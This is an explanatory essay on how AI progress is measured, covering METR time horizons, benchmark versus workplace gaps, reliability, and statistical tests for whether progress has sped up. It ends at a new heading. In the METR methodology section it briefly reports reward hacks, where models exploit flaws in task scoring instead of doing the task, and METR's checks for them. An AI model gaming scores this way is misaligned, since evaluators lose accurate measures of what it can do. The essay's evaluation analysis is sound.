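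METR's researchers proposed the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world. Critics reply that the time horizon has the same problem. The essay *Where's my ten minute AGI?* argues that requiring high reliability can shrink a one-hour horizon more than tenfold, and that METR's tasks need far less context than real ones.

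Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated the gap between benchmark and real-work horizons using data from inside AI companies. At 80% success, the horizons implied by benchmarks were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data for the same model, and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The benchmark horizons are themselves estimates, because Naam converted ECI scores into METR horizons. For the best model available on 1 September, with an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours, Naam found ratios of 133 and 177, which imply real-work horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

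The companies' documents support the general picture. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to step in at least once. Google reported in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that it had found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research and that people remained involved. About 88% of code changes at Google still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

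But a gap in level is very different from a gap in growth rate. If horizons on real work are 33 times shorter but grow just as fast, they are five doublings behind, and with a doubling time of 4.3 months they will reach today's benchmark figure in about 22 months. If they also grow more slowly, the delay gets longer every year, and benchmark-based forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they go. Naam claims that both gaps exist, and says that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than the METR trend.

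OpenAI published newer figures in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to EconoTimes, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks the share rose from 13% to 35%. A curve of the kind that METR uses, drawn through the middle of each band, turns these percentages into rough horizons:

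| OpenAI's internal tasks | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 80% horizon, if 15% of tasks are impossible | 17 minutes | 33 minutes | 7 months |

The 80% horizon is 16 minutes, close to Naam's 12, so the gap in level looks real. The growth rate is much less certain. At 50% success, OpenAI's agents improved nearly as fast on real work as models did on METR's tests. At 80% they hardly improved, but 16 minutes is far below the two-hour edge of the data, so small errors in the percentages change the estimated horizon a lot.

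The last row addresses an objection that critics also raised with Naam. Some real requests are impossible to complete, for example because the data is missing or the idea was wrong. The 15% share is invented, but if the true share is similar, agents must succeed on 94% of the feasible tasks to reach 80% overall, which shortens the horizon and hides improvement. Removing the impossible tasks doubles October's 80% horizon and cuts the doubling time from 19 months to 7.

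OpenAI also changed its method for this comparison, and warned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. The figures understate the improvement if researchers now hand over harder work, and overstate it if they have learned which jobs agents do well. Success rates varied widely by job, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

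The best reply on the gap in level is that METR had already described gaps this large. In a January note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) put horizons for using a computer by sight at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, while horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those for software. So nobody should have expected a single horizon to hold for all work.

That reply doesn't rule out a gap in growth rate, and there are good reasons to expect one. METR admits that test designers mostly choose tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in a year or two. Developers also rely on reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the main open question as how far gains on checkable tasks carry over to work that is harder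 to check. Kinniment and colleagues included such work in November, and METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful.

Naam is probably right that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do unaided in an office. The claim that real-world progress is also much slower may be true, but it is based on a few months of data at one success rate.

### A model's best and its everyday performance

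The choice between 50% and 80% matters because people rarely want an assistant that is right half the time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues at Google (2026) studied reliability on much simpler material. They collected 544 questions that people find easy, building them from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, over repeated tries and close variants of the same question, the average fell to 86%.

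Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped far less with these than with text. So a model can be excellent at written mathematics and still misread a simple picture.

This makes daily use misleading in both directions. Someone who asks 30 easy questions a week and gets correct answers to 97% of them will see about one silly mistake a week. The mistake will be memorable, because a person who made it would seem incompetent, but it is almost no guide to the hardest task the model can do. Someone else may try one difficult problem, get a brilliant answer and assume that the model can be trusted with simple ones. Everyday error rates may well be lower than the exam's, since the exam's questions came from known failures. But even a model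 that is 97% reliable at each step has only a 74% chance of finishing a ten-step job without a mistake.

### Straight lines and curves

On ordinary axes, the ECI has risen in roughly a straight line, or two straight lines with a bend in 2024, while METR's time horizon curves sharply upwards. The two charts show much the same progress on different scales, but people use the first to argue that progress is steady and the second to argue that it is explosive.

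"General capability" has no unit like the degree, which represents roughly the same amount of heat anywhere on the temperature scale. We can usually use tests to rank models, but not to show that one is twice as good as another or that the latest improvement was bigger than the one before. Stretching one part of the scale and squeezing another keeps the models in the same order but turns a straight trend line into a curve.

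In METR's data, the share of tasks that the best models solve has risen along fairly straight lines, and each extra six percentage points or so goes with one doubling of the time horizon. Progress therefore looks steady when measured by tasks solved, but exponential when measured by the human hours those tasks represent. The difference may have more to do with people than with AI, because the time a task takes someone rises steeply as it gets harder for them. A specialist may do in an hour what would take a beginner weeks of study, but we wouldn't normally call the specialist a hundred times as intelligent.

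Measuring progress in hours leads to odd conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 one of about 12. On this scale, the gain of about 7 hours from a minor version update was a bigger advance than the entire history of AI up to Opus 4.5. Naam's 33-fold gap looks smaller on the ECI. At Epoch AI's original rate of five points per doubling, it is about 25 points, slightly more than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

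The argument weakens any claim that AI in general is accelerating, because a bend in the trend can come from the scale used to measure it. In 2024, new tests of reasoning appeared at about the same time as reasoning models, which might have skewed both the ECI and METR's scale (one benchmark, WeirdML, showed no bend). The argument matters much less for a forecast about something specific, such as whether agents will complete 80% of four-hour tasks at OpenAI by next October, because the answer doesn't depend on which scale one prefers for intelligence.

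### Four signals worth following

A non-specialist with an hour to spare every few months could follow METR's time horizons, the ECI, OpenAI's figures for tasks completed without help, and a business survey.

METR's time horizon has the longest record and an easily understood unit, and is worth checking at both 50% and 80% success. The ECI covers many more tests, so quirks in METR's task set are less likely to distort it. Both come from organisations that don't sell AI models. If only one measure speeds up, the most likely explanation is a change in its tests.

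OpenAI's figures are the closest to real work, so they deserve attention, even though the company chooses what to publish and the record is less than a year old. If horizons rise on METR's tests but unaided success at OpenAI does not, that would be good evidence for Naam's view of growth. OpenAI has given no date for another update, so the figures may stop coming.

How much AI is changing ordinary firms is a separate question, and the Census Bureau's survey figures on business use of AI are a better measure of it than share prices or revenue. Share prices move for too many other reasons, and revenue combines how useful AI is with how much of it people use.

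All four could miss a new kind of ability. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) reproduces a 2016 table of what AI could do, which doesn't include programming, mathematics or answering questions. Somebody tracking the abilities it listed would have had good data but missed most of what followed. Breakthrough news is useful for finding out what AI has started doing, but not for judging how fast it is improving.

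## Reading a single new result

News of a better AI model often comes with a single number, such as the 12-hour time horizon that METR published for Claude Opus 4.6. METR needs about a thousand test runs and a fair amount of statistics to produce that number, and reasonable choices along the way can change it by a third for the same model.

### From tasks to a time horizon

For most of 2026, METR used a task set called Time Horizon 1.1, which contains 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar problems. Of these, 66 are very short, 157 come from a broader collection called HCAST, and 5 come from RE-Bench, a set of harder problems about making machine-learning code perform better. Each task has written instructions and a scoring program that checks whether an attempt passes.

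METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks, and times them. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. For example, times of one hour and four hours give two hours, not two and a half. Fithian reports that 29% of the tasks had no usable measurement, so METR used an expert's estimate for those.

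To test a model, METR connects it to a scaffold, which is software that lets the model use tools and see the results. Staff adjust the scaffold on a small practice set, then do six independent runs of each task in the main set. Some passes are reward hacks, where the model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. METR looks for these with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious runs before anyone changes a score. The process takes at least one or two weeks, and METR doesn't test every model.

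Six runs of the same task provide less information than one might expect. Fithian calculates that if every run were an independent toss of a weighted coin, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all passes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. A model usually either can or can't do a particular task, so repeating it adds little, and testing more tasks would help much more than adding runs.

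METR fits a curve to the passes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon and β determines how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is one half. The fitting program finds the h and β that make the observed results most likely. It gives tasks from large families less weight, so that twenty versions of one problem don't count as twenty separate problems.

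The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. Setting p to 0.8 gives

exp(−β(log2 h − log2 t)) = 1/0.8 − 1 = 1/4

β(log2 h − log2 t) = ln 4 = 1.386

t = h × 2^(−1.386/β)

With h = 12 hours and β = 0.41, the exponent is −3.38, so the 80% horizon is 12 hours halved 3.38 times, or about 1 hour 10 minutes. That agrees with METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6. In a March 2026 research note, METR gives the model's 50% horizon as 11 hours 59 minutes and reports that one adjustment would raise its 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes. The unadjusted 80% horizon is therefore about 1 hour 10 minutes.

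With the same two values, the curve predicts success rates for tasks of any length:

| Length of task for a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 81% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |
| 48 hours | 31% |

The model fails nearly one in five of the tasks that take a person an hour, but should still manage four in ten of those that take three working days, so 12 hours isn't a limit on what it can do.

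### Why the shape of the curve matters

Part of that gentle slope comes from the choice of formula. The curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so when a model fails a few of them, the best fit becomes flatter everywhere. METR demonstrated this by altering the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. The change only improved the model's results, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours.

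METR tried about ten other ways of drawing the curve. For recent models, the reasonable ones lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR then left out one family of tasks at a time and tested how well each version predicted the results for that family. A curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, probably because six runs on 228 tasks aren't enough to estimate a separate slope reliably.

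Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting program also contained an outright mistake, a penalty on steep slopes that made every curve a little too flat. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to just under 12.

### Few long tasks, and rough guesses at their length

Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. The other 26 times are estimates. METR compared estimates with measured times for some shorter tasks and concluded that 80% of estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. A task estimated at 12 hours could therefore easily take 4 hours or 40.

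Such errors tend to inflate the measured horizon. The tasks listed as longest are there partly because somebody overestimated them, just as the students with the best marks in one exam tend to do slightly worse in the next. A model that solves those tasks then gets credit for longer work than it did. To estimate the effect, METR added extra noise to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR could not rule out a correction of zero or one as large as 60%. In a simpler check, METR treated every task longer than eight hours as exactly eight, which cut recent horizons by 10 to 15%.

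Counting failed human attempts pushes the figure the other way. METR averages only the times of successful attempts, but if half the people who tried a task gave up, the task was probably harder than that average suggests. When ErnestScribbler took the failures into account, horizons rose by 28 to 47%. So a reader who suspects that 12 hours is wrong still can't tell whether it is too high or too low.

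METR's published intervals cover a different source of error, the choice of tasks. Its program repeatedly draws a random sample from METR's own task families, tasks and runs, fits the curve again and records how much the estimate varies. This method produced the range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Adding more long tasks narrows the interval. METR's upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate on the older set of 170 tasks and 2.3 times on the larger set.

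These intervals can make comparisons between models look more doubtful than they are. GPT-5's runs from 117 to 480 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's from 170 to 729, so they overlap heavily. But each interval shows how much a model's score might have differed with a completely different set of tasks, and these two models were tested on the same set. If that set happened to be easy, it would have raised both scores. So we can be much more confident that Claude Opus 4.5 is better than GPT-5 than we can be that its horizon is close to 320 minutes.

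### When the test changes

In January 2026, METR replaced its old task set with Time Horizon 1.1, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53. The models stayed the same, but their horizons didn't:

| Model | Old set | New set | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
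| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

On the new set, horizon estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. Comparisons between models also changed. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old set but only 1.5 times on the new one. Dividing Claude Opus 4.5's figure from the new set by GPT-5's from the old set gives 2.3 times, which is wrong because it matches neither set's ratio.

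METR also switched to different software for running the tests. On the old tasks, this alone changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon from 122 minutes to 164 and o3's from 94 to 78. Most of the differences were probably due to chance, although o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly better with the old software.

The new set soon became too easy. It had no tasks longer than 30 hours. On the day in May 2026 that METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Once a model passes most of the longest tasks, the results can show that its horizon is long but give little indication of how long. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already called for much longer tasks, because most of those behind the original chart had taken contractors eight hours or less.

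### The November 2026 update

In measurements published on 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues used tasks that would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones. These tasks let METR report a horizon of about a working week, well above the old ceiling, for models such as GPT-6 Astra.

The November result is good evidence that fast growth continued, but weak evidence that it got faster. Its doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is shorter than the 131 days METR reported in January, but within METR's 95% interval for that figure, 107 to 161 days. The 21-day difference is also smaller than the 34 days by which January's change of tasks moved the estimate. The working-week horizon is close to what January's rate predicts. If Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes had doubled every 131 days, it would have reached about 37 hours after a year.

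Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, as Faisal notes. Cost is probably one reason, since timing four people on a week-long task means paying for a month of skilled work, and some of them will fail. If the estimators tend to overestimate the longest tasks more than shorter ones, the trend will look too steep. There is no comparable second series to test this against, because most public measurements of this kind come from METR, as Costa's audit showed.

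Fithian sees no reason to assume that the roughly regular relationship between how long a task takes a person and how hard it is for AI continues beyond the range of the old tasks. Difficulty could level off again, as it did between 2 and 30 minutes, which would make the step from 16 hours to 40 easier than it looks. It could also rise more steeply, which would make the step harder.

METR's open-ended tasks tested judgement, and the models did much worse on them. In one task, models designed evaluations. METR's staff had no use for these evaluations but rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". The bar was presumably lower than what METR would need for real work. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article from the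 same day quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised by the results.

Faisal concludes from results like these that AI is improving far more slowly at judgement than at work with a checkable answer. That may be true, but METR's results aren't enough to establish it. The ratings have no unit and cover only a few tasks, so going from clearly below a bar to borderline above it within a year could be slow or fast progress. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". For now, the chart shows rapid growth in work that is easy to measure, and progress on other work remains uncertain.

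### Whether developers can tune models to the chart

Critics worry that companies may train models to do well on METR's chart. Such a model might do better on METR's public tasks than on its private ones. Of the 228 tasks, 34 (about 15%) are public, and METR found that leaving them out changed the 50% horizon by only 5 to 10% for most models.

Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception. Without the public tasks, its horizon fell by 40%, or almost five hours, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from four RE-Bench problems. Claude Opus 4.5 had failed one of them every time and passed the other three between a quarter and half of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 passed three of the four every time and the remaining one in 86% of runs.

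When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench problems, and it also did well on similar problems elsewhere. METR therefore thinks the scores are genuine and show how much a few tasks can matter. That seems the most likely explanation, but a company could also get such results by training on close imitations of the tasks, and it could still truthfully deny having trained on the tasks themselves. Keeping tasks private gives little protection against training on imitations.

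The longer record better supports the overall trend. Horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, but METR first published the chart in March 2025, so nobody could have tuned the earlier models to it. METR also found similar exponential growth in other fields, although the horizons there were often much longer or shorter. The speed-up since 2024 is harder to defend. Epoch AI found it in three measures of progress, but these focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers have deliberately concentrated their training.

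Whether that counts as gaming depends on what a reader wants to know. If a company trains its model on thousands of programming exercises and the model gets better at programming, the chart correctly shows that improvement. A reader would be wrong to assume that the model had improved as much at everything else. Deliberately imitating METR's tasks would be worse, since the gains might not even carry over to ordinary software work. But it should be detectable, because the model would do unusually well on METR's chart and no better than expected on other tests.

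### How far one result should change an estimate

A forecaster should move an estimate only part of the way toward a noisy measurement. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, and a doubling time of 4.3 months implied that its time horizon would be about 8 hours. Suppose a forecaster was 95% sure that the true figure lay between 4 and 16 hours, a range of two doublings. METR then measured 12 hours, with an interval that spans about 3.6 doublings.

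The standard way to combine two such estimates is to work in doublings and weight each by one over the square of the width of its range:

weight of the new measurement = (1/3.6²) / (1/3.6² + 1/2²) = 0.24

The estimate should therefore move about a quarter of the way from 8 hours towards 12, measured in doublings, which gives just under 9 hours. A measurement 50% above the trend justifies raising the estimate by only about 10%.

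This calculation treats the two estimates as independent, but they aren't quite, because the trend also comes from METR's tasks. It also makes a forecaster slow to notice a real change, since it discounts every surprise in the same way. So it helps to look at the raw results too. Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally, but pointed out that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. This was a better reason to expect more from AI than the 12-hour estimate, because it didn't depend on the shape of a curve near the end of the data.

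A reader who sees any headline score, whether it is a time horizon or a percentage, can ask some fairly simple questions:

- How many tasks did the model attempt? For a score near 50%, the margin of error in percentage points is roughly 100 divided by the square root of the number of tasks. With the 122 tasks of Agents' Last Exam, that is about nine points either way. With 1,000 questions it is about three.
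- How reliable is the model at the level in the headline? If a model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a curve as flat as Claude Opus 4.6's, its 80% horizon is less than four hours.
- Did the earlier model take the same version of the test, with the same software?
- Is the score close to the maximum?
- If the headline compares AI with people, did anyone actually measure the people?
- Who ran the test, and did they look for cheating?
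- Can customers use this model, at a price they would pay?
- What would the existing trend have predicted? When progress is steady, some model sets a record every few months, so a record alone is no sign that anything has changed.

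## Testing whether the pace has changed

A forecaster who moved only a quarter of the way towards Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon was assuming that the trend had stayed the same. To test that assumption, researchers need results from before and after the suspected change, so they can compare how well a straight line and a line that bends fit the data. The arithmetic is fairly simple, but the test needs more data than most people expect, and it is easy to mistake noise for a bend.

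### One line or two

A researcher first draws the straight line that keeps the total squared distance from the scores as small as possible. (For time horizons, the scores are logarithms.) The researcher then tries a line that changes slope at some date, called the breakpoint, and adds up the squared distances again.

The bent line always fits at least as well as the straight one, because a bent line with the same slope on both sides is a straight line. A better fit therefore doesn't by itself show that the pace has changed. The straight line has two adjustable numbers, a starting height and a slope. The bent line has two more, a second slope and the date of the bend. A curve with enough adjustable numbers can pass through every score, so it fits the errors in the scores as well as the trend.

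One remedy is to add a penalty for each adjustable number. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, is a score for comparing curves in this way:

BIC = n × ln(S/n) + k × ln(n)

Here n is the number of results, S is the sum of the squared distances and k is the number of adjustable numbers. The curve with the lower BIC is the better choice. With 17 results, the bent line's two extra numbers add 2 × ln 17 = 5.7 to its BIC, so its S must be at least 28% lower for it to be the better choice.

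Another remedy is to test which curve predicts better. In expanding-window cross-validation, a researcher fits each curve using only the results known by a past date, such as June 2024, and measures how far its predictions miss the later results. The researcher then adds the next result, refits the curves, and repeats this until the series ends. A curve that has bent to follow noise will predict later results badly, even though it matches the earlier ones well. This test resembles real forecasting, though its earliest rounds rely on very few results.

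### How many releases it takes

Suppose an invented index has risen by 8 points a year for a long time. A new leading model comes out every three months, and random errors in its score have a standard deviation of 3 points. Progress then doubles to 16 points a year. A researcher who draws a new line through only the releases since the change will get a slope with a typical error of

standard error = σ / √Σ(t − t̄)²

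where σ is the noise, t is each release date in years and t̄ is the average date. Four releases come at 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 years. Their squared distances from the average date add up to 0.3125, so the standard error is 3/0.559, or 5.4 points a year. Measured slopes usually fall within two standard errors of the true one, so a true 16 could come out anywhere from 5 to 27. The old pace of 8 is well inside that range. With eight releases the standard error is 1.9 and the range is 12 to 20, which leaves out the old pace.

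The table's last column gives the chance of measuring a slope clearly above 8, meaning one so high that an unchanged trend would produce it only about once in 40 tries.

| Releases since the change | Months from first to last | Standard error, points a year | Chance of detecting a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 5.4 | 32% |
| 5 | 12 | 3.8 | 56% |
| 6 | 15 | 2.9 | 80% |
| 8 | 21 | 1.9 | 99% |

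Waiting helps more than having extra models over the same period. If companies released seven models in the first nine months instead of four, the standard error would fall only from 5.4 to 4.5. Smaller changes take longer to detect. Even with eight releases, the chance of detecting a speed-up from 8 points to 12 is little better than 50%.

Detecting a change is harder in practice than in this example. The example assumes that the researcher knows when the change happened and knows the old pace exactly, though in reality the old pace is also an estimate. It also assumes that each error is independent of the last. Real errors tend to come in runs, because successive models take many of the same tests and a quirk in those tests affects all their scores.

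The example is strict in one respect, though, because it lets the new line start at any height, so a one-time jump doesn't count as faster growth. A researcher who assumes there was no jump can make the new line start where the old one ended. The standard error after four releases then falls to 2.2, and a doubling of the pace becomes detectable within a year. But if there was a jump, this test can't distinguish it from faster growth. A single jump of six points, followed by growth at the old pace, would on average look exactly like a doubling.

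### Choosing the date after seeing the data

People usually look at a chart, notice where it seems to bend, and then test for a change at that date. This makes the test far too easy to pass, because noise will make almost any series look steeper after some date.

Suppose a researcher tests 12 possible dates for a change in pace, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 46%. Neighbouring dates use mostly the same data, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

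The Chow test compares one line fitted to the whole series with two separate lines, one before a possible change and one after. It produces a number called F, which is large when the two lines fit much better. *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* (2021) explains that a researcher who knows the date of the change in advance can compare F with the ordinary thresholds. If the date is unknown, the standard correction is to calculate F for every allowed date, take the largest value, and compare it with higher thresholds designed for that search. The allowed dates exclude both ends of the series, where one of the lines would have hardly any data.

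In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) show how much difference this makes. They tested how well AI models design machine-learning experiments while a separate coding agent runs them, and calculated two scores from the same runs. One is a compute multiplier, on which a model scores 2 if it matches the best human expert's result with half the compute. The other measures how good the final result is, regardless of compute.

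To test each score for a break, Jaffe and Sherburn searched all the allowed release dates for the largest F. They ran the same search on 3,000 artificial series that had similar noise but no break. For the compute multiplier, the largest F was 26.5, and fewer than one in 1,000 of the artificial series reached that value. The multiplier's doubling time fell from 14 months to 3 in December 2025. For the quality of the final result, the largest F was 7.2, also in December 2025. Because 12% of the artificial series reached at least that value by chance, Jaffe and Sherburn reported no break in that score.

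With 17 models in the fit and the date chosen by searching, chance alone would produce an F of at least 7.2 one time in eight. If the date had been fixed in advance, the probability would have been only 0.8%, and many researchers would have published the result as a clear acceleration.

The two scores can disagree because a model that finishes slightly ahead of the expert may have passed the expert's best result much earlier. The computing it saves can then grow quickly while its final results improve at the old pace, doubling every 14.6 months. So even a proper test of whether progress has sped up can give different answers depending on which kind of progress the researcher measured.

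### The speed-up of 2024

In December 2025, Epoch AI tested whether the pace of the ECI had changed. It extended the index back to the end of 2021, which gave it 149 models, including 17 that had set a record. It then tried 5,000 possible dates for a single change in the trend's slope, and 8 April 2024 fit best. The frontier rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and by 15.5 points per year after it.

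The bent line's BIC was 47.0, against 50.4 for the straight line, which means the data favour the bend by about 5.7 to 1. Someone who had given a speed-up a 20% chance beforehand should have raised that to about 59%, and someone who had given it 50% should have raised that to 85%. When Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the records, the bent line had the better BIC about 80% of the time. The 90% intervals ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the size of the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for its date.

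This evidence was good but not overwhelming. The BIC counted the date as one ordinary adjustable number, which is probably too small a penalty for a date chosen as the best of 5,000 candidates. Epoch AI compared the bend only with a straight line, not with a gradually steepening curve. It also required the two halves of the line to meet, so a jump in 2024 could have been mistaken for a change of slope.

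Epoch AI's April 2026 report compared eight curves on four measures of progress. The simplest was a single straight line. Two others allowed a sudden change. One used separate lines for reasoning models and for all other models, and the other was a line with a breakpoint wherever the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) justified one. The remaining five sped up gradually: a line with a logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

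The measures were the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code. Epoch AI prepared the data for each in four ways, in case the result depended on which models it counted:

- only models that set a record when they came out
- all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind
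- the best score available on each day
- the best score on each day, with the gaps between records filled in by straight lines, so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress

It judged the curves mainly by how well they predicted scores up to six months ahead, a period chosen in advance. On the first three measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. The conclusion held for all four ways of preparing the data.

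Several of the gradual curves predicted nearly as well, and dropping a few data points sometimes changed which curve predicted best. The test is therefore much better evidence against steady progress than for any particular shape of acceleration. The shape matters a lot for long-range forecasts, because some of these curves soon rise far above the others.

Splitting the models by type only partly avoids the problem of choosing a date after seeing the data. Developers' methods determine which line each model belongs on, but Epoch AI already knew by then that reasoning models had done well. The categories also don't isolate a single change. Within the same few months, developers began using more reinforcement learning and letting models do more computing before they answered, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which mattered more.

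The split also helps explain why the earlier result put the supposed change in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September. Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI put progress at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. The reasoning line was already almost 5 points above the other line in September 2024, and if both are extended backwards, they cross in February 2024. A bent line that can't jump has to turn near that crossing, so it may date the change months too early even if nothing happened before September.

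WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML measures a different skill, because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Developers haven't concentrated their training on working under those limits. But the data include only about a year of models from before the change, so they could easily fail to show a real speed-up.

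The 2024 speed-up looks real for mathematics and programming, which dominate the three measures that accelerated. It is still unknown whether anything similar happened in fields such as legal advice or management, because no benchmark of such work covers enough models from before 2024.

### How soon a test could raise the alarm

Ho and colleagues tested whether benchmark scores could be used to detect an acceleration while it was happening. They simulated about 60 models a year taking a changing set of benchmarks, and made the pace of progress suddenly double. They then estimated each model's capability from its scores and fitted a line with one bend to the most capable models over time. They counted an acceleration as detected when the line was sufficiently steeper after the bend. With moderate noise, they detected the doubling within two to three months.

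This is far quicker than in the invented example, mainly because the simulated scores were much more accurate. In the settings that Ho and colleagues give as typical, the noise equals about one month of progress, compared with four and a half months in the invented example. Noise also had the largest effect within the simulations: raising it from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Whether progress sped up by a factor of two, four or eight made surprisingly little difference.

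The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. If there is a one-in-ten chance that a speed-up has begun, and the method never misses one, the chance that an alarm is real is only about 23%. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further. Epoch AI's popular summary mentions the two to three months but leaves out the false alarms, which makes the method sound much more dependable than it is. The summary also notes that the simulations had a single sharp break, while a real acceleration might be gradual.

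When Ho and colleagues ran the method on real data, they found a break in April 2024 and a 1.95-fold speed-up. This was just below their threshold of 2, so it didn't count as a detection. A lower threshold would have detected the speed-up but produced even more false alarms.

### Two years to establish a change

The first hint came in March 2025, when METR's original time-horizon paper suggested that the doubling time might have fallen from seven months to four during 2024. The ECI did not exist until October 2025. Epoch AI's first test followed in December, 20 months after the date it found for the change, and Epoch AI's report on its work in 2025 still called the change a "potential acceleration". The broader test on four measures was published in April 2026, two years after the change.

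Progress on these measures had probably already sped up by November 2024, when many people decided that AI had stalled, but nobody had the data to show the speedup.

Part of the delay came from the lack of a good index, and that problem won't recur. The 13 reasoning models that set ECI records up to June 2026 typically lie only about 1.2 points from their trend line, and a new record came about every seven or eight weeks. With so little scatter, a doubling from 8 points a year to 16 would probably be detectable after five records, or roughly seven months. This estimate assumes that researchers know when the change began and don't mistake a jump for a change of slope.

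The evidence for a second speed-up, in 2026, is much more preliminary. In the spring, Todd described one of the strongest signs of it as "just a single data point". METR's later estimate of 1.9 times covers only Anthropic and relies partly on scores that outsiders can't check. The public ECI records allow a rough independent test. The date to test, October 2025, comes from METR's study, so there is no need to search for one.

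The result depends on whether GPT-5 Pro, which OpenAI released on 7 October, is counted in the earlier or the later period. With it in the later period, the pace rose from 14 points a year to 18, and a Chow test gives a 6% probability that a difference this large would arise by chance. With it in the earlier period, the pace rose from 13 points a year to 17, and the probability is 21%. Neither result is convincing evidence that the pace changed. The public records up to June are compatible with either a modest second speed-up or none.

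Epoch AI also publishes a range that has a 90% chance of containing the next record if the reasoning trend continues. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166. The trend line reached that score in late September, so the record was not evidence of a change. But the range is wide, running from 164 to 174 for 12 November 2026, with the trend at 168. If the pace had doubled on 9 June, the expected score by that date would have been 174, the top of the range. A new record would therefore have had about an even chance of falling within the range, even after five months of progress at twice the old pace.

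## Judging whether a speed-up will last

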